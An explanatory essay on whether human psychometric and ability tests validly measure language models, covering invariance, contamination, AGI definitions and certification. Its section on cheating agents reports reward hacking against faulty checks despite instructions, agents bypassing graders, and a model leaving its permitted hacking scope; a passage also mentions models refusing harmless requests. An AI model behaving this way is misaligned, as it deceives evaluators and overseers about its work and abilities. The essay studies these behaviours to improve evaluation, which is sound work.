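Sühr and colleagues compare giving an AI a human psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Test designers choose the questions and the scoring by studying answers from a particular group of people.
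2. A score therefore has its usual meaning only for that group, unless someone shows that the test works the same way elsewhere.
3. Language models don't belong to the group, and researchers who test them rarely check for invariance.
4. So a model's score isn't evidence that it has the human trait.

They add that the trait a test measures may not exist in machines. Personality tests, for example, summarise regular differences in how people think, feel and behave, but models may differ from each other in other ways.

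Their worked example is a personality item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, which means the trait explained 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation. The item's loadings on the other four traits were also below 0.3, the usual minimum for a meaningful loading.

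This example is weaker than it looks, because the human loading comes from differences between people, while the differences between 100 runs of one model come mostly from the random way it picks words. Even a model with a stable personality might show no pattern in that noise. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to drop them. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that the test also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as having the model play different characters.

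Invariance can also fail between models, so a questionnaire that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for individual people and compared the loadings pair by pair. The number of items with significantly different loadings ranged from 0 to 23, depending on the pair and on what the models were told about the people.

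### Evidence from ability tests

Most of this evidence concerns personality, which capability levels don't cover. On ability tests, researchers have mainly checked whether the same questions are hard for people and for models. Under the Rasch model, if a test is invariant, its questions have the same order of difficulty for people and models, apart from chance differences.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, show why total scores can't settle whether a test measures the ability a level names. They took schoolchildren's answers to mathematics questions and randomly reassigned each child's right and wrong answers to different questions. Every child kept the same total, and therefore the same percentile, but the difficulty of the questions in the shuffled data was almost unrelated to their original difficulty (a correlation of 0.07). The correlation between two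 groups of real students was 0.93. Language models told to answer as particular students reached 0.58 at best. The models' figure measures how well they imitate children, which isn't quite the same as what they find hard themselves.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested the second question directly, with 21 models from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

| Test | Correlation between human and machine difficulty | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
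|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are far below 0.93, which is evidence against strict invariance, but the last column shows that models almost never failed the questions people find easy. Much of the mismatch arises because nearly every model solved many of the questions, and questions that every model solves can't be ranked by difficulty. At least 90% of the models solved each of about three-quarters of the medical questions. The estimates are also rough because they come from only 21 models.

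Hard medical questions separate strong students from average ones, but they distinguish few models from one another. A high percentile on a medical test is therefore weaker evidence of how far a model's medical ability extends than it is for a student.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) measured how much probability smaller models gave to the right answer. The models matched students best on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models were more confident about the ones children found harder.

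Translating an ability test can also change how hard its questions are. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), 48% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, differed significantly in difficulty for language models from their English versions. Averaged over both tests, the shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English might have a 28% or a 72% chance in another language. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty, so a level that a model earns in English needs checking before anyone applies it to Swahili.

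### Replies to the argument

In defence of human tests, how hard a task is for people does predict whether models succeed at it. ADeLe's ratings, which use descriptions that make sense to people, predicted models' results on new tasks, and METR's human times predict models' success on average. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises studies in which questions kept much of their human order of difficulty when models answered them, though how much varied widely between subjects. This predictive value doesn't show that equal scores mean equal ability. In the made-up table, the same questions could be hard for people and for the models with a higher intercept, and those models could still score 20 points too high on each.

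Testers can also use questions the model has never seen, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, so that it can't succeed by remembering the answers. But it can still succeed on a new question through skill with the answer format, and a question meant to test logic can instead test reading.

The most promising reply is that testers can check a cognitive profile against real work. If systems with higher planning scores reliably finish more freelance projects, the score is useful for choosing a system, even if a person with the same score would do much better or worse. This evidence doesn't require the test to measure planning in the same way in people and machines, but it also doesn't justify saying that a system plans as well as the median adult.

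Such a check would need many systems, because a correlation of 0.5 between planning scores and completed projects across 25 models would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.75. Burnell and colleagues also say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the job it will do, so a hospital would still have to test the system on hospital work.

Sühr and colleagues discuss a different defence, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks are good at ranking models even when the scores themselves are unreliable. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests with new pictures, models' accuracy changed but their order mostly didn't. Rankings are enough for choosing the better of two models, but levels depend on whether a score is above a fixed line. If every model loses ten points on a rebuilt test, their order stays the same but several may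 drop a level. Sühr and colleagues add that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so they can't be used to compare models with people.

They would rather have tests built for AI, but these need validating too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) evaluates a questionnaire about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and fell into five clear groups. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated only 0.09 on average with the models' descriptions of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

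The questionnaire gave consistent results, which is called *reliability*, but it was not valid. This finding applies directly only to self-descriptions, whereas in an ability test a model performs a task. Contreras also found a problem that affects ability tests with AI graders. Self-descriptions of one trait, responsiveness, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that designers should check a new test against human judgement or real outcomes, not only against AI graders.

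### Questions seen in training

Even a well-designed test gives the wrong level if a system gets its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include the test questions. The model may then reproduce what it has memorised, as Ye, Jin and colleagues explain in *Large language model psychometrics* (2025). Models did significantly worse on new questions that closely resemble those in GSM8K, a maths test, than on the originals. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination.

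Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions, and a third of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it remembers all those answers, it will score 1/3 + (2/3 × 60%), or 73%. If people average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model will rise from the 50th percentile to just above the 90th, and from Competent to Expert, even though it can't do anything new.

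Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training models on the answers, but they can still improve their models with a particular test in mind. Bean and colleagues warn that years of work on one popular benchmark can favour methods that suit it, even without such training. Testers therefore need to replace the questions from time to time and check whether scores fall.

Whether memorising counts as a fault depends on the ability being tested. A model that has memorised the capital of every country knows geography, so a test of knowledge should give it credit, but a test of reasoning shouldn't give credit for a memorised solution to a logic puzzle.

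### Agents that cheat

AI agents can also pass a test by exploiting the way it is marked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one of the visible checks expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to work around the checks, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could still pass by deliberately writing code that returned the wrong answer. Scoring by the checks alone would rank this agent above an equally able one that was honest.

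*CheatBench* (2026) found that current agents often cheat across ten categories of task. Subtracting a fixed rate of cheating from a benchmark score can't correct it, because the rate depends on how testers word the task, which tools they allow, how the grader behaves and which harness they use.

Cheating may also be most common where it most distorts the level a system is given. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, gave a model called Beam hacking exercises with a permitted scope. Beam stayed within the scope in all five runs where it could solve the exercise that way, but went outside it in four of the five runs where that was the only way to succeed. Five runs is very few, but if the pattern is general, agents will cheat mainly on tasks they can't do honestly, which are the tasks that decide whether a system reaches the next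 level.

Testers can look for cheating in the record of each run. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) did this for 1,300 attempts at very long software tasks. A language model helped rate each attempt from 0, for honest engineering, to 0.85 or more, for a finished product that deliberately bypassed the checker. The ratings are based on behaviour, so they fit a scale that does not depend on how systems work inside.

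What to do with the cheated runs is less obvious. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on 15 of those.

| Treatment of the 15 cheated passes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 60% |
| Leave them out | 45 of 85, or 53% |
| Count them as failures | 45% |

With a pass mark of 50%, the agent reaches the level under two of these rules but not the third. Counting cheated runs as failures is the safest choice for someone who wants the work done, because a cheated task isn't done. But it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have completed some of the 15 without cheating. Testers could find out by closing the loophole and rerunning those tasks. Contamination is harder to correct, because a remembered answer can look just like one the model worked out.

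### A comparison of AGI definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asks instead whether independent judges could use AGI definitions to reach a verdict in public. The study rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. It uses one example for each approach, and the last row of its table combines popular claims.

| Definition | Can be tested | Requires breadth | States the role of autonomy | Names its standard of comparison | Stable over time |
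|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A Definition of AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Levels of AGI framework is strong in treating generality as a separate dimension and in saying exactly how autonomy fits in. It is only partly successful on testing because Morris and colleagues describe what a benchmark should be like but don't supply one. Their percentiles also need more detail, and nobody has set a procedure for changing the levels or the tests.

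The high mark for breadth seems generous. Under the study's rule, a definition should fix its range of domains in advance, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing a system's results. Morris and colleagues deliberately left their list of tasks open, which would fit a partial mark better. The high mark *A Definition of AGI* received for testing is also debatable, because each grader chooses the tests. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, designed the criteria and gave all the marks, and says other people still need to try the method.

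High marks on these criteria don't establish construct validity. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of experience with human intelligence tests makes *A Definition of AGI* easier to apply, but doesn't show that the adapted tests measure the same thing in machines.

### Who certifies a level

The study also records who wrote each definition, who declares that a system has met it, who gains from that verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Google DeepMind wrote and published the Levels of AGI, and the choice of tests, certification and future revisions remain tied to the company. Aguilera Briones describes this arrangement without treating it as evidence that anyone has rated a system dishonestly.

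Under this arrangement, a laboratory can still claim a level its system hasn't reached, even without reporting false results. Suppose the system is just below the Expert line, and sampling error gives it a 30% chance of passing each of five reasonable tests. If the laboratory runs all five and the errors are independent, the system has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of passing at least one, and the laboratory can then claim the level by announcing only its best result.

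Publishing the tests, the pass mark and the comparison group before anyone runs the system would prevent this. Outside testers could also keep the questions private, search for leaked answers, check the records for cheating and publish every result. Burnell and colleagues already ask for outside checks of this kind in DeepMind's protocol.

Under Aguilera Briones's criterion of stability, a change to a scale should apply only to later results, and earlier results should remain interpretable. ARC-AGI's designers announced and explained the move from their first benchmark to the second, but the new puzzles were harder, so the scores aren't comparable. A company that has just missed a level could instead make the test easier.

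Taking the job away from the laboratories wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Aguilera Briones warns that a government ministry may have its own reasons to want a particular verdict, so its decisions would need outside review too. An auditor can also confirm a score without knowing whether the test is valid. An auditor could have corrected OpenAI's bar exam percentile by asking which test-takers it referred to. But someone would have to study a language model's legal work to find out whether the exam predicts how well the model does it.
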